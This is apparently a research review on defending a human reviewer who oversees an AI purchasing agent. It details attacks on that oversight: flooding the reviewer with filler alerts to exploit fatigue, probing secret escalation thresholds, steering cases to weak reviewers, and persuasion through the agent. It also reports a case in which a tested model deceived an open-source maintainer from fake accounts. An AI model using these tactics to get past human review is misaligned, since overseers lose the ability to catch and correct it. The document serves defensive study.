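Using the same assumed fatigue curve as before, Turan simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, sending 50 harmless actions first got the harmful one approved 40% of the time, because the reviewer had already handled about 44 requests. When the guard escalated only 26% of routine actions, the attack never worked until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. Its success rate then rose to a maximum of about 80% at around 250 actions.

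Escalating less therefore forces the attacker to send more, but doesn't stop the attack. The 26% policy would probably also do worse in practice than in the simulation. Its initial perfect record depends on the guard always sending the harmful action to the reviewer, but a careful attacker would word the fillers to look suspicious and the harmful offer to look routine.

According to Turan's curve, a supplier could get much of the benefit of flooding through timing alone. The manufacturer's reviewer has a catch rate that averages about 81% over the day but falls to 34% by the last alert, so a supplier that always sent its worst offer then would have a much better chance of getting it through. Putting 32 fillers ahead of the offer would lower the catch rate to 20%, the lowest on the curve. If she instead read the day's 90 cases in random order, her average would be about 60%. A purchasing system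 can easily shuffle cases that expire tomorrow, but not those that expire in an hour.

Flooding can work even on a reviewer who never gets tired, because every attempt is another chance for her to make a mistake. If she catches 80% of manipulated deals, a supplier that submits three independent ones has about a 49% chance of getting at least one approved, and about an 89% chance if it submits ten.

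In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding an imperfect approver with requests always succeeded when nothing limited them. It still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when they allowed only one open request per session and six calls a minute, and locked the agent out after three refusals. None of the seven agent frameworks where they could measure this had any such limit, and in five of them a single model turn could raise 20 requests.

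The approvers in those tests were programs with assumed error rates, and the flood came from an agent that an attacker had fully taken over. A supplier has less control because it has to provoke the purchasing agent into escalating. But it may need less, since each offer can be a new attempt.

Kodathala and colleagues found that asking only about the most important actions was barely safer than asking about every action, although it would have saved the reviewer a lot of time. They tested several policies with an approver who became more likely to approve after each request. In a session of ten tasks, asking about every action let 35% of attacks succeed, asking about none let 62% succeed, and asking only about amounts and new payees let 31% succeed. In most of the attacks that succeeded under this last policy, the harmful action was allowed without a request. The ranking of the policies changed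 with the assumed rate of fatigue.

An automated check can stop crude attempts to flood the reviewer with requests. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a prototype that protects the digital signatures an agent makes for its operator. When the operator had asked for something specific, the prototype blocked all 60 attempts to substitute something else, without sending the operator any requests. But the full volume of requests could return if the attacker chose the substitute's name carefully or the operator's goal was vague. Purchasing instructions are often vague, so the manufacturer shouldn't rely on such a check to keep the queue short. The prototype also had no limit on the number of requests it passed on.

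### Steering cases to the wrong reviewer

A counterpart might also influence who handles a case. Systems such as DeCCaF and FALCON learn to decide which person or model should judge each case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked a system of this type in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*. The system sorted images into 100 categories, sending each image either to a model or to one of three simulated experts, one of whom was weak.

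An attacker could push images towards the weak expert by making small changes to them, which cut accuracy from 72.8% to 13.4%. The attacker changed only who got each image, so the model and the experts were as good at the task as before. Sending images to any unsuitable judge, without aiming for the weak expert, cut accuracy to 17.2%.

Montreuil and colleagues then trained the system to withstand such changes. Its accuracy was 64.8% when the attacker aimed for the weak expert and 49.8% when the attacker aimed only for a poor match. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 67.0%.

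The attacker calculated these changes from the system itself, which a supplier usually couldn't do. But a supplier could learn that a junior deputy covers the lunch hour, or that orders under $5,000 go to someone who knows little about valves, and time or price its offers to reach that person. The manufacturer could reduce that risk by choosing at random among qualified reviewers.

An attacker can also trigger false alarms to harm someone else. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could make a language model's safety filter reject a user's legitimate requests, either by planting specially written text or by tampering with the filter's training. The filters it tested are now old, but attackers could try something similar on any detector that raises false alarms. For example, a supplier that inserted a suspicious phrase into a competitor's product listing could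 get the competitor's quotes held for review while its own went straight through.

### Getting the company to turn escalation off

If alerts become annoying enough, the company may stop asking for them. Many Claude Code users did much the same with permission requests, even though nobody was deliberately pushing them to.

Giving up escalation would be a costly mistake for the manufacturer. With the reviewer who catches 80% of manipulated deals, escalating the 58.5 alerts earns about $52,000 a day more than accepting them all. The 32 fillers cost only about $1,600 a day in extra reviews. But a manager would see that about 81 of 90 alerts had been harmless and that good quotes had expired while they waited. The bad contracts that the reviewer stopped don't appear in the accounts. Listing alerts by supplier would help, because it would show that one supplier had caused a third of them.

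A counterpart can also reach the same goal more quietly by winning an exemption from review. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a system that learns from the reviewer's decisions. When she consistently approves a type of act, the system can suggest that she approve the whole type once, after which such cases stop reaching her. The learning component can tighten the agent's limits but can't loosen them without her agreement, which is a sensible safeguard. However, a patient supplier could still send harmless deadlines for months until she agreed to exempt them.

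After about 190 harmless deadlines in a row, ordinary statistics would put the chance that the next one is manipulative below 1.6%, with 95% confidence. At that risk, accepting without review is the manufacturer's best choice. But the calculation assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and a learning-aware counterpart can choose when to stop being honest. An exemption is therefore much safer if the reviewer still checks a random sample of exempt cases.

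### Random inspection

Random checks could also limit the damage from flooding, because the reviewer can decide in advance how many cases to read. The checks can deter manipulation without catching every manipulator if the penalty for being caught is severe enough.

Suppose a manipulator gains $8,000 when the reviewer misses it and loses $32,000 when she catches it, perhaps because the manufacturer stops buying from it. Let *s* be the chance that she inspects a manipulated deal and catches it. On average, the manipulator gains

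8,000(1 − *s*) − 32,000*s* = 8,000 − 40,000*s* dollars

That is no longer positive once *s* reaches 20%. Since *s* is the inspection rate times the catch rate, the manufacturer needs more inspections if its reviewer catches less.

| Catch rate | Share of manipulated deals she must inspect |
|---|---|
| 80% | 25% |
| 39% | 51% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 13.6% | Inspecting all of them isn't enough |

With Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate was 13.6%, manipulation would still pay about $2,560 a time even if they inspected every deal.

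Reading a random quarter of all 1,000 exchanges would take the reviewer about 21 hours a day. If she chooses only from the alerts, which include 90% of manipulative exchanges, she can catch the same share of manipulative exchanges by reading about 28% of the alerts, or 16 a day. The agent could then accept the rest, but only if the threat had already driven most manipulators away. Otherwise the manufacturer would approve bad deals with almost no checks.

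Flooding weakens this arrangement too. If the reviewer keeps reading 16 alerts a day while a supplier adds 32 fillers, the chance of catching a manipulated deal falls from 20% to about 13%, and cheating becomes profitable again. To prevent this, she would have to read about 25 a day. Reviewing a fixed share of each supplier's alerts, rather than a fixed total, solves most of the problem because a supplier that sends more fillers gets more inspections.

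Deterrence also requires somebody to respond to the penalty. A sales agent trained only on the price of each deal won't become more honest just because its owner might lose a customer next year. If the customer does leave, the owner might retrain or replace the agent, but only after finding out why the customer left.

If counterparts are anonymous, the penalty disappears, because a supplier that the manufacturer has dropped can come back under another name. The chance of being caught has to be at least 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + penalty), so with no penalty the reviewer would have to catch everyone. Blycha and colleagues want every agent to be registered to an identifiable person or company, and want businesses to refuse unregistered agents. The penalty would then follow the supplier from one agent to the next. Until then, random inspection suits a manufacturer with long-standing suppliers much better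 than one buying in an open marketplace.

### Limits on each counterpart

The most direct defence against flooding is to limit how many alerts one supplier can have waiting. If each supplier can have only one open case, a flood mostly delays the supplier that sent it. OWASP similarly recommends capping how often agents can ask people for approval and setting separate quotas for each agent.

A supplier can get around a per-agent limit by using more agents. For agents that copy themselves, Blycha and colleagues propose setting one rate for the whole group, so that the group doesn't get more of the reviewer's time by copying. The manufacturer could likewise apply its limit to the company that receives the payment, which is harder to change than an agent's name.

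Limits can also hurt honest suppliers, particularly large ones. A supplier with 50 honest exchanges a day causes an average of 2.5 false alarms, so a limit of two alerts a day would block some of its quotes on about 46% of days. The limit should therefore grow with the amount of business a supplier does, although a supplier could then raise its limit by placing many small, honest orders before it starts flooding.

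Suspending a supplier is a harsher version of the same defence. If the manufacturer suspended any supplier after three refused deals, and its reviewer wrongly refused 5% of honest deals, the same large supplier would be suspended after about 24 working days despite dealing honestly. Counting only refusals from the past week would make this rarer. A competitor could also try to get the supplier suspended by sending suspicious messages in its name, so the manufacturer should first confirm who sent them. If only one company makes the valve, suspending it would also cut off the factory's supply.

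### Deposits and fees

The manufacturer could require a deposit that suppliers lose if the reviewer finds they manipulated the agent. If the reviewer reads every alert and catches 80% of the manipulated deals among them, a manipulator has a 72% chance of being caught. A deposit of about $3,100 would then make manipulation unprofitable, even for a supplier that planned to disappear afterwards.

The deposit deters bad offers but not fillers. The reviewer finds fillers harmless, so the supplier gets its deposit back each time. Only a nonrefundable fee makes flooding expensive. At $50 an alert, the cost of a review, the flood of 32 fillers would cost the supplier $1,600 a day. But honest suppliers would also pay about $2,500 a day in total for the detector's false alarms, and would presumably add it to their prices.

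If the manufacturer kept the deposits, it would also profit from accusing suppliers, so the marketplace or another neutral party should hold the money and decide disputes. A supplier should lose its deposit only if there is evidence against it, such as a price rise announced for Friday that never came. Large suppliers can tie up $3,100 in every negotiation much more easily than small ones, so high deposits might leave the manufacturer with fewer suppliers to choose from.

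### Narrowing the mandate under load

Blycha and colleagues would have the software narrow what the agent may do, or require a second approver, when alerts exceed an agreed rate. Narrowing suits a purchasing agent well. During a flood of alerts, the manufacturer's agent might lose the power to sign new contracts but still reorder standard parts. The reviewer would then have fewer cases to read and could do less damage if tired.

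A counterpart can then shut down part of the manufacturer's purchasing whenever it likes. A supplier whose contract is about to expire might flood the agent to stop it from signing with anyone else. Blycha and colleagues point out that wrongly narrowing an agent's authority can also put its principal in breach of contract. If the manufacturer had promised to confirm orders within a day, for instance, a narrowed mandate might stop the agent from confirming them in time. They propose that the contract itself limit how far the agent's authority can shrink.

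The manufacturer would do better to narrow the agent's powers only towards the supplier causing the alerts, which it could do if it knew where they came from. A flood of alerts spread over many apparently unrelated suppliers would still force it to narrow the agent's powers towards all suppliers. Blycha and colleagues have not tested the proposal and list empirical validation among their open questions.

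### Adding a second approver

Adding a second reviewer cuts the average time from 86 minutes to about six if the two share the 11.3 alerts an hour and each case needs only one of them. If every case needs both, the queue can get much longer, because each reviewer still has 11.3 alerts an hour to read and the case has to wait for the slower one.

Requiring two approvals catches more manipulation. If each reviewer independently caught 80% of manipulated deals, the two together would catch 96%, though they would also refuse nearly 10% of honest deals, compared with 5% for a single reviewer. The reviewers probably wouldn't be fully independent, because both would read the same case file and each might rely on the other to check it.

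Requiring a second approver during a flood therefore helps a supplier that wants delay, since every filler then takes up two people's time. The manufacturer could instead bring in a second person to share the queue, and reserve double approval for contracts above a certain size. OWASP also recommends spreading work among reviewers as the load changes.

### Hiding what causes an alert

A supplier that knows exactly what triggers an escalation can set it off whenever it wants, or stay just below the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret makes both harder, but the supplier can learn it by experimenting. Suppose the agent answers small orders at once and sends larger ones to a reviewer, and the threshold is somewhere between zero and $100,000. A supplier could find it to within $1,000 in seven offers by always testing the middle of the remaining range.

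The agent reveals the threshold by answering some offers more slowly than others. If it answered every offer at 10 a.m. the next day, suppliers couldn't tell from the timing which ones a person had read. A moderate flood wouldn't change anything suppliers could see, and the reviewer could read the day's cases in random order. The manufacturer would lose offers that expired overnight and some of the speed that made an agent attractive.

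Varying the threshold at random also makes it harder to find. But when rules are secret or keep changing, honest suppliers can't learn how to avoid false alarms and can't easily challenge a refusal. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules that are easy to obey, such as "never send new bank details by message", and keep the suspicion scores private.

Rules that stop suppliers from splitting up large deals can also give them a way to trigger escalation. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, splitting a payment into small pieces always worked until they limited the total over a short period, and then it never worked. Their approval system requires a new approval after five actions or $200 in ten minutes. A supplier that knew about such a limit could reach it on purpose with a burst of small, honest offers. Counting each supplier's total separately would at least stop one supplier from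 using up the others' allowance.

All of these defences work better when the manufacturer knows its counterpart. A new counterpart in an open marketplace has no record to base a limit on, no future business to lose and perhaps no name that anyone can check. The manufacturer may do best to give strangers no access to its reviewer, so that they cannot flood the reviewer with escalations. Its agent could buy small quantities from them within a strict mandate and decline everything else.

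## Can the reviewer be protected from manipulation?

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a bad contract if someone talks her into it. Most research on this risk is about people who take advice from an AI system, or AI systems that mislead their own overseers, so it applies only by analogy to a buyer judging an offer from a supplier's agent.

### How a counterpart reaches the buyer

The simplest way for a manipulator to reach the reviewer is through the case file, which quotes the supplier. Planted instructions have much less effect on a person than on an agent, but a false deadline can work on the reviewer much as it worked on the agent.

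The purchasing agent can also pass the manipulation on to the buyer. If it believes that prices will rise on Friday, it will recommend signing, and the buyer probably trusts her own company's agent more than she trusts a supplier. OWASP describes a similar case in which an attacker's hidden instructions make an AI office assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. An employee who trusts the assistant then sends the money without having read anything the attacker wrote.

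Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, include Human-Agent Trust Exploitation among the ten main risks of AI agents. They describe it as confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. They present the list as a response to real incidents and name an incident for six of the ten risks, but not for this one.

An agent may become too persuasive even if no counterpart has influenced it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers often train models on people's approval. A tired reviewer tends to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training on her decisions would teach the agent to write that way. The agent would then relay a supplier's false claim to her in the style most likely to get it approved.

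Finally, a counterpart can contact the reviewer directly. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, describe a case from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. To pass the test, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It proposed the change from a fake account, endorsed it from another, pressed the project's maintainer by e-mail to accept it, and falsely reassured a user who asked questions. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The people involved were vigilant and the attempt failed. The institute later simulated the situation, and GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive.

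The model had no deal to negotiate, but the maintainer was in a similar position to the buyer. He had to approve or refuse a stranger's proposal, and the stranger had also supplied the support for it.

### The German threat model

Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treat human oversight as something that can be attacked like a computer system. They start from the premise that an effective reviewer must understand the case and the AI system involved, be able to change the outcome, control her own actions, and want to do the job properly. For each of six standard types of cyberattack, they then ask which of these four requirements it threatens.

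| What the reviewer needs | Attacks that weaken it | Proposed countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Planted instructions or poisoned training data change how the AI system behaves, and altered logs hide it | Openness about the system's components and training data, simulated attacks |
| Power to intervene | The AI system gains enough privileges to override her | Simulated attacks, intrusion detection, control of network traffic |
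| Self-control | Someone steals her login and acts in her name, or threatens her | Training against phishing and impersonation, encryption, a safe way to report threats |
| Fitting intentions | Someone bribes her | Anti-bribery training, rules on conflicts of interest, compulsory disclosure |

The model is useful for finding weaknesses that a purchasing department might overlook. For instance, it includes a channel for outsiders to report problems directly to the reviewer. These reports can alert her to a fault that the AI system would never mention, but a supplier could also use the channel to lobby her.

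The countermeasures that Ditz and colleagues propose offer less protection against plain persuasion. The false deadline for the valve contract is an attack on the buyer's knowledge, and it can work even when the logs are intact, the login is secure and the buyer is honest. Knowing what data the purchasing agent was trained on won't help her judge whether the supplier's price will go up. Training her to recognise manipulation comes closest to helping. Ditz and colleagues present their countermeasures as a minimum and leave it to later research to measure how well they work.

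### What happens when an AI system argues for the wrong choice

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. 120 people recruited online each made four decisions, with a conversation with an AI adviser before each one. They chose between two job candidates, picked an investment fund, chose a business strategy to present to a board, and decided how much of their computer a coding agent could access. In two of the four conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or buy a fund that paid the broker a high fee.

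The participants did what the dishonest adviser wanted 65.4% of the time. Giving the adviser a profile of the participant's personality and knowledge made no significant difference, though the sample may have been too small to show one.

In half of the experiment, a second model, the "warden", read the conversation and could privately warn the participant, but couldn't block anything. With a warden, the dishonest adviser succeeded 30.4% of the time. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the adviser, Gemini 3 Flash. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at both persuading and warning.

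These participants were in much the same position as a buyer whose purchasing agent has come to believe the supplier. If she did only as well as they did without a warden, she would catch 34.6% of manipulated deals, just short of the 39% she needs. Each escalation would then lose the manufacturer about $51 compared with refusing automatically.

Persuasion may not account for all of the 65.4%, because every participant had an adviser and some would have chosen badly alone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) provides a better comparison. It describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which a control group makes its decisions from static information cards without talking to the model. The manufacturer could copy this design with the planted cases it uses to test its buyer. If she saw half of them with the agent's argument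 and half with only the facts, the manufacturer would learn whether the argument helps or misleads her.

People also follow AI advice that is wrong by accident. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which a model had low confidence, and some of them saw the model's two candidate answers. Those who did adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the candidates raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but brought no significant gain when the model was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most useful.

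Other results are more encouraging. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions together with a computer. The computer misled them on only 1.7% of the occasions when it could have, and they missed useful help on 3.9%. People can evidently learn when to trust an AI partner, at least if it isn't trying to deceive them.

Experts disagree about how much persuasion matters. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to consider scenarios inside AI companies, such as an engineer deciding whether to accept flawed code. On average, the researchers thought a scheming AI would raise the chance of a harmful decision by 20 to 30 percentage points. For the flawed code, one put the increase below five points, expecting automated monitors to find the flaw anyway. Another put it above 30, expecting engineers to trust an assistant that is usually reliable. Buyers could come to trust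 a purchasing agent in the same way. After an agent has been right about 200 contracts, the buyer has good reason to believe it about the next one, and a supplier that deceives the agent benefits from that trust.

### Showing the buyer facts without the agent's argument

The checking model in auto mode sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the checker into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved something.

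Anthropic tested an alternative checker that could read the agent's messages and the material the agent had found, and it did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Another version, given only the commands, let the fewest dangerous ones through but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

For the valve contract, the equivalent of auto mode would be to show the buyer only the factory's original request and the exact terms. She could tell from these that nobody had asked for a 12-month contract. But they wouldn't help her decide whether $83 is a good price, because that depends on what happens on Friday.

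Levy and colleagues ran into a similar problem in early tests of models judging other models. The judges were generally good at spotting manipulation on questions with a correct answer, but failed when they couldn't see the documents behind the argument. Anthropic's checker works without the documents because it mainly determines whether the user authorised an action, but a buyer judging whether a claim is true needs the evidence.

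It therefore makes more sense to remove the argument and keep the evidence, and tests on people give this some support. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. The assistant was meant to help, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with evidence that a counterpart had selected or invented.

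OWASP gives partly contrary advice. It recommends AI-written summaries that explain the agent's decisions, to help reviewers decide faster. These would save the buyer time on honest cases, but if the agent writing the summary believes the supplier, the summary is also the easiest way for the supplier's claim to reach her. If the company wants summaries, a model that hasn't talked to the supplier could write them from purchase records and the contract.

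*Adjust for Trust* (2025) introduces one experiment by noting that people given long explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without checking them closely. The experiment tests whether it helps to show supporting explanations only when a user trusts the AI too little. This may be sensible with an honest system, but in a negotiation it could do serious harm, because the buyer would get more arguments for signing just as she became suspicious.

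Levy and colleagues suggest having a trusted model rewrite an AI's messages in neutral language. This could remove flattery and pressure, but the false claim would remain, since "the supplier says its price will rise by 12% on Friday" is already neutral. The rewriting model would also have to read the supplier's text, so it too would need protection from instructions planted there.

### What the buyer loses with the agent's account

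An honest agent often knows things that aren't in the contract. It may have found that the only cheaper valve failed an inspection, or that this supplier's last three deadlines were real. If the buyer doesn't see this, she may refuse a good deal or spend half an hour rediscovering it.

Anthropic accepts a similar drawback. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. In the valve case, the buyer might see an order for 1,000 valves and not know whether the number came from the factory's production plan or from the supplier's suggestion.

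Hiding the argument can also hide the best sign of manipulation. A buyer who saw the fictitious "Geneva Coffee Convention" in a message would know at once that something was wrong. If the software reduced the message to an offer of $2, she would see only a low bid. Levy and colleagues likewise note that a bad argument can make an overseer more alert.

By the manufacturer's figures, each percentage point added to the buyer's catch rate is worth about $12.30 per alert, and each extra percentage point of honest deals she refuses costs about $8.50. Suppose that without the agent's account, she refused 15% of honest deals instead of 5%. That would cost about $85 per alert, so her catch rate would have to rise by about seven percentage points to make up for it. A gain that large seems achievable if persuasive agents do as much harm as they did in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, but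 nobody has measured the gain for purchasing.

The company can keep much of the useful context by having the agent point to records instead of describing them. Rather than writing "The cheaper valve failed inspection", the agent links to the inspection report, which the purchasing system fetches from the company's own files. The agent can still mislead the reviewer by choosing which reports to mention, so the system should also show her standard records that the agent didn't pick, such as every quote for that part in the past year.

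### Deciding before reading the recommendation

The buyer can still read the agent's account. As Mitchell and colleagues suggest, she could write down her own decision before she reads the recommendation. They would also let people choose whether to see the AI's view.

Some older evidence supports the idea. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that design features can reduce overreliance on AI by making people think before they accept its suggestions. They studied mistaken advice, whereas a determined manipulator would try to change the buyer's mind after she had written down her answer.

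The written answer helps there too, because it records the change. OWASP recommends flagging decisions that reviewers first refuse and later approve in suspicious circumstances. The purchasing system could prompt the buyer to name the new fact that changed her mind. If she can point to an inspection report, the agent's account has given her new evidence. If she has only read a more forceful version of the same claim, the system could send the case to a colleague.

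This method protects her only from the recommendation. If the case file contains a false claim that steel prices have risen, her first decision will be wrong too.

### A second model that argues back

Of these defences, only the warden comes with a test on people whom an AI was deliberately misleading. It cut the dishonest adviser's success rate by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for access to files and 38 for the board presentation. The drop for the hiring decision was 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

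It also made people more wary of honest advisers, whose success fell by an average of 8.6 points. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. A warden might also misread the advice of a purchasing agent, which constantly weighs price against delivery time. The effect was less harmful with files, where people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered it the files it needed.

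If the manufacturer's buyer had a warden and did as well as the participants, she would catch 69.6% of manipulated deals. If the share of honest deals she refuses also rose by the 8.6 points, from 5% to 13.6%, each escalation would earn about $307 instead of losing $51. With 58.5 alerts a day, the warden would add about $21,000 a day.

Wachowiak and colleagues don't know how much of the benefit came from what the warden wrote. The warden's presence alone may have put people on guard, or any alert might have had the same effect. In purchasing, every case the buyer sees already comes with an alert, so a further warning might add less than it did in the experiment.

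They also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which a model replaced the human participant. A weak warden, no more capable than the model it protected, cut the adversary's success from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as capable as the adversary cut it to 10.8%. Instructing the target to be sceptical did nearly as well as some of the wardens. However, no single model was a good substitute for human participants, so these figures are better evidence about protecting the purchasing agent than about protecting the buyer.

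A warden could go further and make the best case against signing. For the valve contract, it might point out that the supplier's public price list shows no increase and that the factory has five weeks of stock. But a warden that reads only the conversation has the same problem as the judges that couldn't see the documents. It may notice that the supplier is applying pressure but be unable to tell whether the price will rise.

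### A second reviewer

Levy and colleagues recommend requiring several people to authorise the most sensitive decisions in AI companies, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest having another person review consequential actions. Neither paper tests whether this protects people from persuasion. If two reviewers each approved 65.4% of manipulated deals, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 43% of them.

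The company could make two reviewers less likely to make the same mistakes by giving them different material. One could read the full conversation while the other read only the terms and the company's records, much as Zanolini's automated approvers each read a different record. If the reviewers disagreed, they would have to work out which claim had caused the disagreement.

The second opinion must also come from someone the counterpart can't supply. In the open-source case, the AI model behind the malicious change endorsed it from another account that appeared to belong to a separate person. A supplier's agent could similarly offer a glowing reference from another customer. The purchasing system should choose the second reviewer, and a reference should count only if the buyer found that customer herself.

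A reviewer who has dealt with the supplier's sales manager for years can judge whether a sudden price rise is out of character, but she may also like him and want to believe him. Pairing her with a colleague who has never met him keeps her knowledge and makes the decision depend less on her feelings about him.

### Checking outside the conversation

All these defences work better if the buyer can check whether the claim is true. Asking the supplier's agent again helps little, since Mythos 5 answered questions with more false reassurances. She needs a source that the agent doesn't control, such as the sales manager at a number from her own records, another customer or a published price index. None of the experiments gave people such a source, so they don't show how often checking would expose a manipulator.

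The reviewer can answer some questions by checking the company's own logs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. The comparison would show whether the purchasing agent had asked three other suppliers for quotes, but not whether those suppliers had answered honestly.

A phone call has limits too. The sales manager may have approved the false deadline himself, or may not know what his company's pricing software will do on Friday. A call still helps because a named person has to vouch for the claim, and he may be less willing to lie than an agent that nobody supervises closely.

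If the buyer can't verify the claim in time, she can make the contract price depend on it. She could agree to pay $83 a valve if the supplier's published price is $84 on Friday, and $75 if it hasn't changed. A truthful supplier loses nothing by accepting, while one that invented the price rise gives up the $8,000 it hoped to gain. The clause has to refer to a price that other customers also pay, or the supplier could make its claim true by raising the price for this manufacturer alone. It also works only for claims that later events can prove false, so it would not help against an agent like Therapist 2.0, which wins concessions by being pleasant to talk to.
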